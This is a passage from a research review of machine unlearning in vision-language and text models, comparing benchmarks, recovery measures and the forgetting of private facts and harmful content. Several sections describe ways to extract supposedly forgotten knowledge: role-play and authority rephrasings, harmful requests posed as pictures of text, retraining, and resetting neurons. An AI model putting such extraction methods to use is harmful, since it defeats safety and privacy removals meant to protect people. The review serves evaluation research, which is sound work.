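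Retraining the models on up to 1,000 unrelated images did not bring the names back. The images came from PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of subjects such as dogs and houses. Forgetting scores rose, but retention fell sharply, so the models were probably getting worse at naming anyone. The failure to recover the names is mildly reassuring for a company whose customers fine-tune a model for other purposes. However, the test did not include photographs of other politicians, which are closer to the forgotten material and might have a different effect.

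### From text to images

A developer who wants a VLM to forget a fact could train it on text alone, since the language model generates the VLM's answers. This takes less computation than training with images, and the developer can reuse methods for text models. Liu, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Meta-Unlearning*, tried this on two VLMs with collections of memes. They detached the language model, made it forget the target using written questions, and reattached it to the unchanged vision encoder. The target was often still accessible when the question came with an image.

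The projector turns an image into vectors that don't match those of any actual words, so a typed name and a photograph of the same person put the language model into different internal states. Unlearning with text changes the model's answers to the typed name. Its loss doesn't measure the answers to photographs, so any effect on them is a by-product.

One proposed remedy is to prepare the language model beforehand. In each practice round, the language model goes through a few steps of text-only unlearning, and the full VLM then answers questions with and without images. The method uses the results to adjust the language model's starting parameters so that text-only unlearning carries over better to the full VLM, and repeats this for many different targets. Afterwards, a developer can handle a new unlearning request with text alone. Compared with the best competing method on each measure,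 this lowered accuracy on the forget set by 10.52 percentage points on average and raised accuracy on the retain set by 20.10.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?*, found the same weakness for facts that models had learned in their original training. They picked 250 people, landmarks, films and other subjects that two families of VLMs could recognise from both a name and a picture. They wrote each question in a text version, such as where Taylor Swift was born, and a picture version, such as where the person in a picture was born. Unlearning with text alone worked poorly on the picture version, whereas unlearning with pictures and text worked on both. They tested with different pictures from those used for unlearning, so the result doesn't depend on one photograph.

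Other results point in different directions:

- Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *CAUSE*, found that gradient ascent and NPO with picture questions carried over only partly to text questions. Their data were mostly facts about invented people, which the models had learned in a short round of fine-tuning, and they measured changes in the loss where Liu, Chen and colleagues measured correct answers.
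- Balaji and colleagues studied harmful requests. After text-only unlearning, LLaVA 1.5 gave harmful answers to only 0.4% of harmful images. After image-only unlearning, it still gave them to 13.9% of written requests.
- *Words Before Pixels* (2026) reports that text-only examples of harmful material were generally easier to unlearn than image-only ones, and that training on full pairs of image and text often worked less well than mixtures that included text alone.

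The kind of target probably explains part of the disagreement. Refusal is a general behaviour, so a model that has learned from text to decline requests about weapons may also recognise the subject in a picture and decline. A fact such as a birthplace is specific to one person, and the model has to retrieve it separately when given the name and when given the face. Most privacy complaints concern facts like this, so I would give more weight to the studies of facts when judging whether a person's details are gone.

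Even the strong transfer of refusals weakened when Balaji and colleagues presented the harmful request as a picture of written text. The models again produced 58% to 69% of the behaviour that unlearning had suppressed. Balaji and colleagues reduced the problem by concentrating the unlearning on the parts of the model that most affect transfer between text and images. Li and colleagues instead keep the model frozen and add learned corrections to its internal vectors from the end of the question onwards, where the model has to turn both picture and text questions into answers.

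A person is also harder to remove than a single fact, because there are many ways to ask about them. On Qwen3-VL-4B, Sun and colleagues applied a version of MMUnlearner that changed only the language part. Correct answers to direct questions about the forgotten people fell from 98.57% to 44.76%, with 93.68% kept for everyone else. But correct answers to indirect questions, which referred to the person through relatives or a combination of clues, rose from 71.11% to 75.56%. The best part to change also varied between models. For direct questions, editing the vision part worked best on the smallest of three Qwen models, while editing the language part worked best on the largest.

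### The Microsoft and UMass study

Microsoft Research's blog post *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (30 November 2026) draws broad conclusions from a test of unlearning. The test comes from *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, August 2026), a paper by the same eight researchers at Microsoft and the University of Massachusetts Amherst. They applied unlearning to one model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and then attacked it. That model is small and handles only text, so the study's figures can't be applied directly to a VLM.

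The researchers taught the model facts about 200 invented authors, with 20 questions on each. They then applied NPO and three other unlearning methods that change the parameters, and tried to extract the forgotten answers. Two methods that work through the prompt failed even ordinary tests once there were more authors to forget. The attacks covered only two forgotten authors, or 40 questions. A second language model rewrote each question in eight styles, such as role play or an appeal to authority, and tried again when a version failed. A third model scored how much of the true answer each reply revealed, and the researchers counted any score above 0.2 out of 1 as a leak.

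| Model | Forget quality, ordinary questions | Replies that leaked under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | – | 87.5% |
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% |

Forget quality measures how closely a model answers the forgotten questions like a model never trained on the two authors. By this measure, the model unlearned with SimNPO was almost indistinguishable from one never trained on them, but three quarters of its replies still leaked information under attack. This is good evidence that ordinary questions are too easy a test of unlearning.

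How much the models retained is less certain. The researchers' main example of a leak is that the author Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, which a model with no training data about him could guess from his name. The threshold of 0.2 also means that a reply containing only a little of the answer counts as a leak. A person who checked ten of the automatic verdicts agreed with seven. In two of the other three, the scorer had counted a wrong reply as a leak.

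Asking the same questions in seven other languages, without any attack, produced leaks in 2.95% of cases. This figure may be too low, because the researchers measured leaks by how many words a reply shared with the correct answer. Leaks were most common in German, at 10%, and there were none in Arabic, Hindi or Japanese, which use other scripts.

### Recovery as a measurement

These studies would be easier to compare if they expressed recovery on a common scale. The report of a leak rate needs two other numbers beside it: the rate for the original model, and the rate for a reference model that never trained on the material, both under the same test. Recovery is then

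$$R = \frac{A_{\text{unlearned}} - A_{\text{reference}}}{A_{\text{original}} - A_{\text{reference}}}$$

where A is the share of correct answers. A value of 0 means that the unlearned model does no better than one that never had the information, and 1 means that everything has come back. In the Microsoft and UMass study, the figures for NPO are 72.8% and 87.5%. If a reference model scored 40% under the same attacks, recovery would be 32.8/47.5, or 69%. If guessable names and the low threshold gave it 70%, recovery would be only 16%.

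If the test involves retraining, the reference model has to receive the same training. Alternatively, researchers can retrain the model on some of the forgotten facts and test it on others that can't be inferred from them. 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment of this kind on text models by Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger, in which accuracy on the facts left out of retraining returned to 88% of its level before unlearning. The return of seven celebrities' names after SLUG was an accidental version of the same experiment.

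In a study published in November 2026, Anthropic tested 23 text models that were supposed to have forgotten facts about hacking, and looked for that knowledge without retraining them. On multiple-choice questions, some models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. But when the researchers compared the probability each model gave to the full text of each answer, 14 of the 23 still ranked the right one first for most questions they had known before. In several models, resetting a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons restored some of the suppressed answers. In models unlearned with gradient ascent or NPO, the right answer seemed to form in the middle layers and disappear only near the output. This matches the retraining results on faces, though nobody has yet examined a VLM in the same way.

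A low recovery score doesn't prove removal either. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) retrained many unlearned text models with the same amount of data. Three versions of Llama-3.1-8B that unlearning had severely damaged regained at most about one percentage point, because they could no longer do much of anything. Two versions of another model, Zephyr, which unlearning had also broadly damaged, regained about 27 and 28 points from scores near chance. Retraining can therefore reveal surviving knowledge even in a badly damaged model, but a small gain in such a model is not evidence of removal.

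Testing unlearned models by retraining them also takes time, so a faster warning sign would be useful. *Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) measured how accessible forgotten facts still were inside text models before any retraining. Models with more accessible facts needed far fewer training steps to recover them (a rank correlation of −0.70, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship), but accessibility was less closely linked to how much they finally recovered (0.35). The measure also couldn't predict which facts would return, so a developer could use it to choose between methods, but not to check whether a particular person's details were gone.

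## Do unlearning benchmarks test memories formed by web training?

Most unlearning benchmarks for VLMs test facts about invented people that researchers have recently taught to a finished model, not memories formed by web training. Some newer benchmarks use celebrities, landmarks and other subjects that models know from their original training, but nobody has a reference model that never saw those subjects. In both kinds of test, the questions, the scoring and the training settings can change which method looks best.

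### Teaching a model invented people

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced FIUBench, a typical unlearning benchmark, in *Benchmarking Vision Language Model Unlearning via Fictitious Facial Identity Dataset*. They chose 400 computer-generated faces and randomly assigned each one a name, an address, a health record and a criminal history. GPT-4o then wrote 20 question-answer pairs about each person, 8,000 in all. Researchers first fine-tune a VLM on all the pairs, then apply an unlearning method to 5% of the people (20 people and 400 questions) and test the model on both those 20 and the other 380.

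MLLMU-Bench (Zheyuan Liu and co-authors, 2025) has the same two stages. According to *PPU-Bench* (Guang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026), MLLMU-Bench has 500 invented people, about 1,200 images and 20,700 questions.

This design makes it practical to train a reference model, which is a second copy of the starting model fine-tuned on the 380 retained people alone. Its answers show how much a model could guess about the other 20 without training on them. Researchers also have a complete list of the records to remove, which nobody has for a web crawl, and they put no real person's privacy at risk.

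The drawback of FIUBench is that the model learns the facts at the end of its training, from 20 questions about each person. A web-trained model may instead have processed a few scattered captions about somebody early on, followed by billions of other examples. The Hubble models retained more of the texts used late in their training, so FIUBench probably resembles a company's last round of fine-tuning more than training on a web crawl.

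### Facts the models barely learned

Unlearning scores mean little if the model never learned the facts. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Before Forgetting, Learn to Remember*, fine-tuned a model on FIUBench and MLLMU-Bench and found that it rarely gave exact details such as a person's name or job. The average probability it assigned to each token of the correct name was 4.25% for FIUBench and 9.76% for MLLMU-Bench. At these rates, the chance of producing a full four-token name is about one in 300,000 for FIUBench and one in 11,000 for MLLMU-Bench.

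The paper that introduces the ReMem benchmark attributes this to two features of the other benchmarks. Each person has only one picture and few questions, and nearly all the questions require recognising the face and then recalling a fact about that person. In ReMem, each of 20 invented people has 100 pictures and 100 questions, and 70% of the questions state the person's name. After fine-tuning on ReMem, LLaVA 1.5 with 7 billion parameters gave the exact details for 91.5% of the training questions and 81.3% of new ones, up from about 13% for both.

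*Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (Khan, Laga and Sohel, 2026) also found weak learning on MLLMU-Bench. The fine-tuned model answered 18.9% of the forget questions correctly, compared with 6.2% for a reference model trained without the people in those questions, so an unlearning method had less than 13 percentage points to remove. The same model scored higher in *Visual-Noise Guided In-Context Distillation for Multimodal Large Language Model Unlearning* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026), but before unlearning it still filled in only 23.9% of the blanks correctly and got 49.2% of the multiple-choice questions right.

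The training recipe partly explains this. When Khan and colleagues trained longer and at a higher learning rate on a smaller set of MLLMU-Bench biographies, the model named the right person 62.2% of the time. The reference model never did, yet it scored 27.6% on a measure of words shared with the correct answer, because the biographies use similar wording. A model can therefore reproduce the style of an answer without getting the name right. This may also explain a disagreement about FIUBench, which Khan and colleagues credit with checking that the model learned the facts first.

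### The Exposure metric

A model may stop stating a fact and still consider it more likely than the alternatives. ReMem includes a metric called Exposure to detect this. For a person's job, for example, the test ranks every job in the dataset by how probable the model finds it, and computes

$$\text{Exposure} = \frac{|A| - \text{rank}}{|A| - 1} \times 100$$

where |A| is the number of candidates and rank 1 is the most probable. With 20 candidates, the score is 100 if the true job comes first, 52.6 if it comes tenth and 0 if it comes last.

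Kwon and colleagues treat lower Exposure scores as better. NPO had the lowest rate of correct answers, but its Exposure remained high, so they conclude that it may only have masked the information. However, NPO's Exposure scores were between 50 and 52, and ranking the candidates at random would give 50 on average, so the model ranked the true answers barely above chance. A score of 0 would be more suspicious, since a model needs some trace of the right answer to rank it last every time. The proper target is the score of a reference model, which could be above 50 if a face or name makes some answers easier to guess.

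### Real and invented subjects compared

Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, tested whether models forget recently taught facts more easily than those learned in web training. They applied the unlearning method NPO, with the same settings, to real and invented people and landmarks. In both LLaVA 1.5 and Qwen3-VL-8B, accuracy on the invented subjects fell sharply during the first pass over the data, while accuracy on the real ones fell much more slowly. Averaged over eight methods, the difference was smaller, partly because some methods had little effect and others wrecked the model.

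The result suggests that benchmarks with invented people make unlearning look easier than it is, but the stage of training may not be the only reason. A famous landmark probably appears in thousands of training pictures, while an invented one appears only in the small fine-tuning set. The researchers also used LoRA, which trains a small number of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed. Facts learned through full fine-tuning might be harder to remove.

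They add a mathematical argument. Suppose the model's score on the target has to fall by γ, and moving the parameters a distance of 1 can lower it by at most K. The parameters then have to move at least γ/K. If such a move can improve other knowledge by at most ε₀ per unit of distance, but also carries a penalty of at least μ/2 times the distance squared, the loss of other knowledge is at least

$$\frac{\mu\gamma^2}{2K^2} - \frac{\varepsilon_0\gamma}{K}$$

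provided that ε₀ is small enough to make this positive. With γ = 1, K = 2, μ = 1 and ε₀ = 0.1, the parameters must move at least 0.5 and the loss is at least 0.125 − 0.05 = 0.075. For fine-tuned facts the loss can be zero, because the developer can go back to the model from before fine-tuning.

The proof depends mostly on the penalty, which is based on the assumption that every change to the model harms other knowledge, even a change to parameters that matter only for the target. Chew and colleagues acknowledge that this is a strong assumption. Returning to the earlier model would also erase the invented people the developer wanted to keep. The formula does not count this loss because it measures other knowledge against the earlier model.

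### How the rankings change

Chew and colleagues' own benchmark, GEMMU, corrects three faults they found in earlier tests:

- Many benchmarks test forgetting on the same examples used for unlearning. GEMMU uses five pictures of each subject for unlearning and ten others for testing.
- Most use artificial knowledge. GEMMU has 139 real people, landmarks, car brands and fruits that the models already knew.
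- Most run every method with the same settings. GEMMU searches for good settings for each one.

ReMem's results show how much the first fault can matter. After NPO, LLaVA 1.5 gave the exact details for 21.8% of the questions used for unlearning, but for 32.1% of questions with new wording and pictures. Chew and colleagues found that such gaps were larger for questions with pictures than for text alone, since the same tower or face can look very different in different photographs.

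Changing the learning rate alone can reverse a comparison between unlearning methods. RMU pushes the model's internal vectors for the forget set towards a random direction. On LLaVA 1.5, it clearly beat another method, KL Min, at a learning rate of 0.00001, but KL Min won by a wide margin at 0.00005.

With all three corrections, the best methods were two of the oldest. GADiff combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. SCRUB pushes the model's predictions away from those of a frozen copy on the forget set and keeps them close on the retain set. The newer MANU, which removes neurons that matter mainly for the forget set, had beaten GADiff on MLLMU-Bench. The table shows the percentage of multiple-choice questions that Qwen3-VL-8B answered correctly, and each method's rank among nine over all question types:

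| Method | Forget, with picture | Forget, text only | Retain, with picture | Retain, text only | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 88.8 | 86.3 | 86.7 | 85.3 | – |
| SCRUB | 3.1 | 41.2 | 84.1 | 87.0 | 1 |
| GADiff | 13.9 | 31.1 | 56.7 | 68.1 | 2 |
| RMU | 2.5 | 83.9 | 84.3 | 85.3 | 4 |
| MANU | 49.7 | 35.6 | 76.3 | 65.1 | 5 |
| NPO | 68.6 | 66.2 | 65.4 | 68.4 | 9 |

On LLaVA 1.5, GADiff came first, SCRUB fourth, MANU sixth and NPO last. GEMMU changed the subjects, the test pictures and the settings together, so the new ranking doesn't show which correction mattered most.

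In RMU's row, the model could no longer answer questions about a pictured subject but could still answer nearly all of them when given the subject's name. GEMMU's ranking is also flawed because it subtracts the forget score from the retain score, so a lower forget score always counts as better. SCRUB's 3.1% is far below chance, which suggests that the model was avoiding the right answer or no longer answering in the expected form.

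### When a forgetting score means something

A model that has successfully unlearned a set of questions should often still score far above zero on them. Khan and colleagues fine-tuned three VLMs on ordinary multiple-choice questions about pictures, with 100 questions to forget and 900 to keep. The reference models, which had never trained on the 100, answered 77% to 82% of them correctly in the main experiments.

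Before interpreting any result, the researchers apply three checks:

- The original model has to beat the reference model by at least 15 percentage points on the forget set, with similar scores on the retain set and no question in both sets. MMBench, one of their sources, has 4,377 rows but only 1,175 different questions. A random split would leave copies of about half the forget questions in the retain set.
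- The scoring has to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. One lenient rule gave a model 0.87 for the correct letter and 0.84 for a wrong one when the prompt left out the answer options.
- The code has to carry out the intended training. Two deliberate errors, including stopping after a single pass, removed nearly all the memorisation without producing an error message.

MLLMU-Bench missed the first check's 15-point threshold by about two points. That threshold is a choice, and the benchmark would pass at 12. The stronger objection is that its range is small compared with the standard error of the difference between two scores on 100 questions, which is 4 to 5 points.

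For models that pass, the researchers measure the distance from the reference model:

$$D = |FA - FA^*| + |RA - RA^*|$$

FA and RA are accuracy on the forget and retain sets, and asterisks mark the reference model. For LLaVA 1.5 on MMBench, the reference model had an FA of 0.81 and an RA of 0.96. The original model scored 0.99 and 0.95, so its distance was 0.19. A model that scored 0.80 and 0.93 would have a distance of 0.04. A model that scored 0.20 and 0.30 would have a distance of 1.27, even though it would seem to have forgotten far more.

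Six methods, run at three learning rates, produced 234 unlearned models. At the lowest rate, ranking the methods by forget accuracy gave nearly the same order for LLaVA as ranking them by distance. At the highest rate, the order on MMBench was exactly reversed, because the methods with the lowest forget accuracy had also destroyed the most other knowledge.

Accuracy on the retain set stayed at 70% or higher in 170 of the 234 models. Of these, 132 scored closer to the reference model than the original model did, but 159 had internal vectors further from the reference model's than the original model's were. This is a reason not to assume that models with similar scores are similar internally. However, each comparison used only one reference model, and two clean models from different training runs would also differ internally. Several reference runs would show how much difference is normal.

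A further test revealed remaining knowledge that the ordinary score had missed. Khan and colleagues trained LLaVA with the answer options in several orders, so that it had to learn the content of each answer rather than its letter. After unlearning, they looked at the questions that the models were meant to forget and now got wrong in the original order. On ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, the models answered 25% of these correctly in all the other orders, compared with 6% for the reference model. On MMBench the rates were 9% and 7%, so the effect may depend on the subject.

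### Real people

PPU-Bench tests knowledge that models already have, without any fine-tuning to teach it. Guang and colleagues chose 500 famous people, wrote questions from their Wikipedia pages and kept those that Qwen3-VL-8B could answer reasonably well. The benchmark has 12,167 questions with pictures and the same number without.

When the task was to forget everything about 30% of the people, the methods mainly stopped the models from linking a face to the facts about that person. After unlearning with GADiff, Qwen's accuracy on multiple-choice questions with pictures fell from 60.4% to 14.0%, while its accuracy on the same questions in text rose from 60.0% to 62.3%. Google's Gemma 3 showed the same pattern. New photographs of the forgotten people also brought back some of the suppressed answers.

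In other tasks, the model has to forget only part of a person's record. In one, it has to forget sensitive facts and keep the rest. MMUnlearner roughly halved Qwen's accuracy on the sensitive facts, with or without pictures, and left the other facts intact. In another, three language models vote on which facts each person would want removed. This is closer to a real request, although an AI's guess about a celebrity's wishes is a poor substitute for asking people. GADiff lowered accuracy on the chosen facts only slightly, from 62.5% to 58.9%.

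To improve this, the researchers added a penalty that applies unless the loss on each fact to forget exceeds the loss on each fact to keep about the same person by at least 1.5. If the two losses are 2.0 and 1.0, the penalty is 0.5. With this penalty, accuracy on the facts to forget fell to 23.5%, while accuracy on the facts to keep stayed at 60.6%, close to the original 61.2%.

Liu and colleagues also used real subjects in their August 2026 study of forgetting across modalities. The table shows Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on the facts to forget after NPO had changed all its parameters:

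| Examples used for unlearning | Questions with pictures | Questions in text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.6% | 85.1% |
| Text only | 71.0% | 49.8% |
| Pictures and text | 45.2% | 62.9% |

Even with the better version, the model could still answer nearly two thirds of the text questions. On questions with pictures, its accuracy on related facts about other subjects fell from 80.8% to 66.1%. The two studies used different methods and training texts, which probably explains why text knowledge remained intact in one and was partly lost in the other.

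Testing unlearning on real subjects avoids the problem of artificial knowledge, but there is no reference model to set a target score, and the original training records are unavailable. Liu and colleagues used a forget set of new passages that models wrote from Wikidata, a public database of facts. Their experiment therefore tests whether knowledge about a subject has been removed, but can't show whether the influence of any particular web page is gone.

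### Invented characters and logos

CoVUBench, a copyright benchmark, again uses invented material. In *Erase Persona, Forget Lore*, Kwon, Yun and Kim (2026) generated 20 characters and logos and checked them against trademark records and with reverse image searches. The pictures show each design in varied forms, such as an action figure or a T-shirt print, because real characters also appear that way. After fine-tuning, LLaVA 1.5 recalled 99% of the key details even for new pictures and questions, so weak learning is not a problem here.

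The researchers then tried to remove 5% of the training data. Gradient ascent removed 82% of the key details, but the quality score for answers about the other designs fell to 50.5, from 78.2 for all designs before unlearning. Training the model to prefer refusals kept this score at 72.0 but removed only 11% of the key details. When the share of data to be removed rose to 20%, gradient ascent and NPO achieved perfect forgetting, but the model could no longer answer questions about any of the designs.

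Kwon and colleagues attribute the refusal method's result to a superficial refusal strategy. That is hard to reconcile with their figures, since a model that refused would not have stated 89% of the key details. The benchmark also tests recall of facts about a character, such as its special ability, rather than copying of a picture. It does not show whether developers could remove a real character that a model learned from thousands of web pages.

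### Knowledge holes

Tests of what a model keeps after unlearning can miss damage close to the forgotten material. *Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models* (You, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "knowledge hole" for such damage, where the model fails on a harmless request that resembles the forget set. For example, a model made to forget step-by-step instructions for something dangerous may also lose the ability to give step-by-step instructions for a recipe.

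To find these holes, they took sentence patterns from the answers to be forgotten, such as "fill A with B", and wrote harmless tasks with the same patterns. They then unlearned 6,128 unsafe examples from LLaVA 1.5 and had GPT-4o rate the model's answers to the harmless tasks from 1 to 10. After unlearning with RMU, the average rating was more than 79% lower than before, while scores on general vision and language tests fell only modestly.

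The retain set in this experiment consisted of science questions, which look nothing like the forget set. A retain set with harmless instructions might have prevented some of the damage. The researchers' remedy instead filters common sentence patterns out of the model's internal vectors before applying the forgetting loss, and also trains the model on the forget set's answers with the content words hidden and the pictures blank. This restored more than 98% of the original quality while the model still resisted all the harmful requests in the test.

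The study concerns harmful content, but unlearning private records could leave similar gaps in a model's abilities. After forgetting one patient's medical form, for example, a model might read other medical forms less accurately. General tests and questions about unrelated celebrities would not reveal this.

### A convincing test of web-data removal

A convincing test would need both a reference model and knowledge from web-scale training. Researchers could plant invented people in the web data before training starts, as the Hubble experiments did with text. Each person would need pictures, captions and documents, with some appearing once and others many times, at different stages of training.

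Two training runs, each including a different half of the invented people, would produce models that can serve as each other's reference. A few more runs would show how much the results vary by chance. This would be expensive for a large generative VLM, but even a smaller one trained on millions of image-text pairs would be more informative than another round of fine-tuning.

The number of people tested also matters. If a reference model correctly guesses a detail for 10% of them, the difference between its rate and an unlearned model's has a standard error of about 4.2 percentage points with 100 people and 1.3 with 1,000. Only the larger test could reliably distinguish the reference model from an unlearned model that still gives the detail for 14%.

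Before unlearning, the researchers would check that the first model knows details the reference model can't guess. Records that it never memorised would need a separate test, since removing them can't lower the score. They would then tune each method on one group of people and report results for another, using new photographs, reworded questions and text-only questions. They would also try to recover the details with hints and retraining, and do the same with the reference model.

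The forget set should sometimes be incomplete, because someone who asks for removal can usually point to only some of the copies on the web. A realistic test would give the unlearning method three of a person's ten pictures and check whether the model still recognises the person. The questions about retained knowledge should cover people with similar names, other documents with the same layout, and other people in the same photographs.

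Harmful concepts would need a separate experiment, because they come from a pattern across many records. Researchers could add an invented, insulting association with a group of people to thousands of captions, train one model with those captions and a reference model without them, and test both on new pictures of the group.
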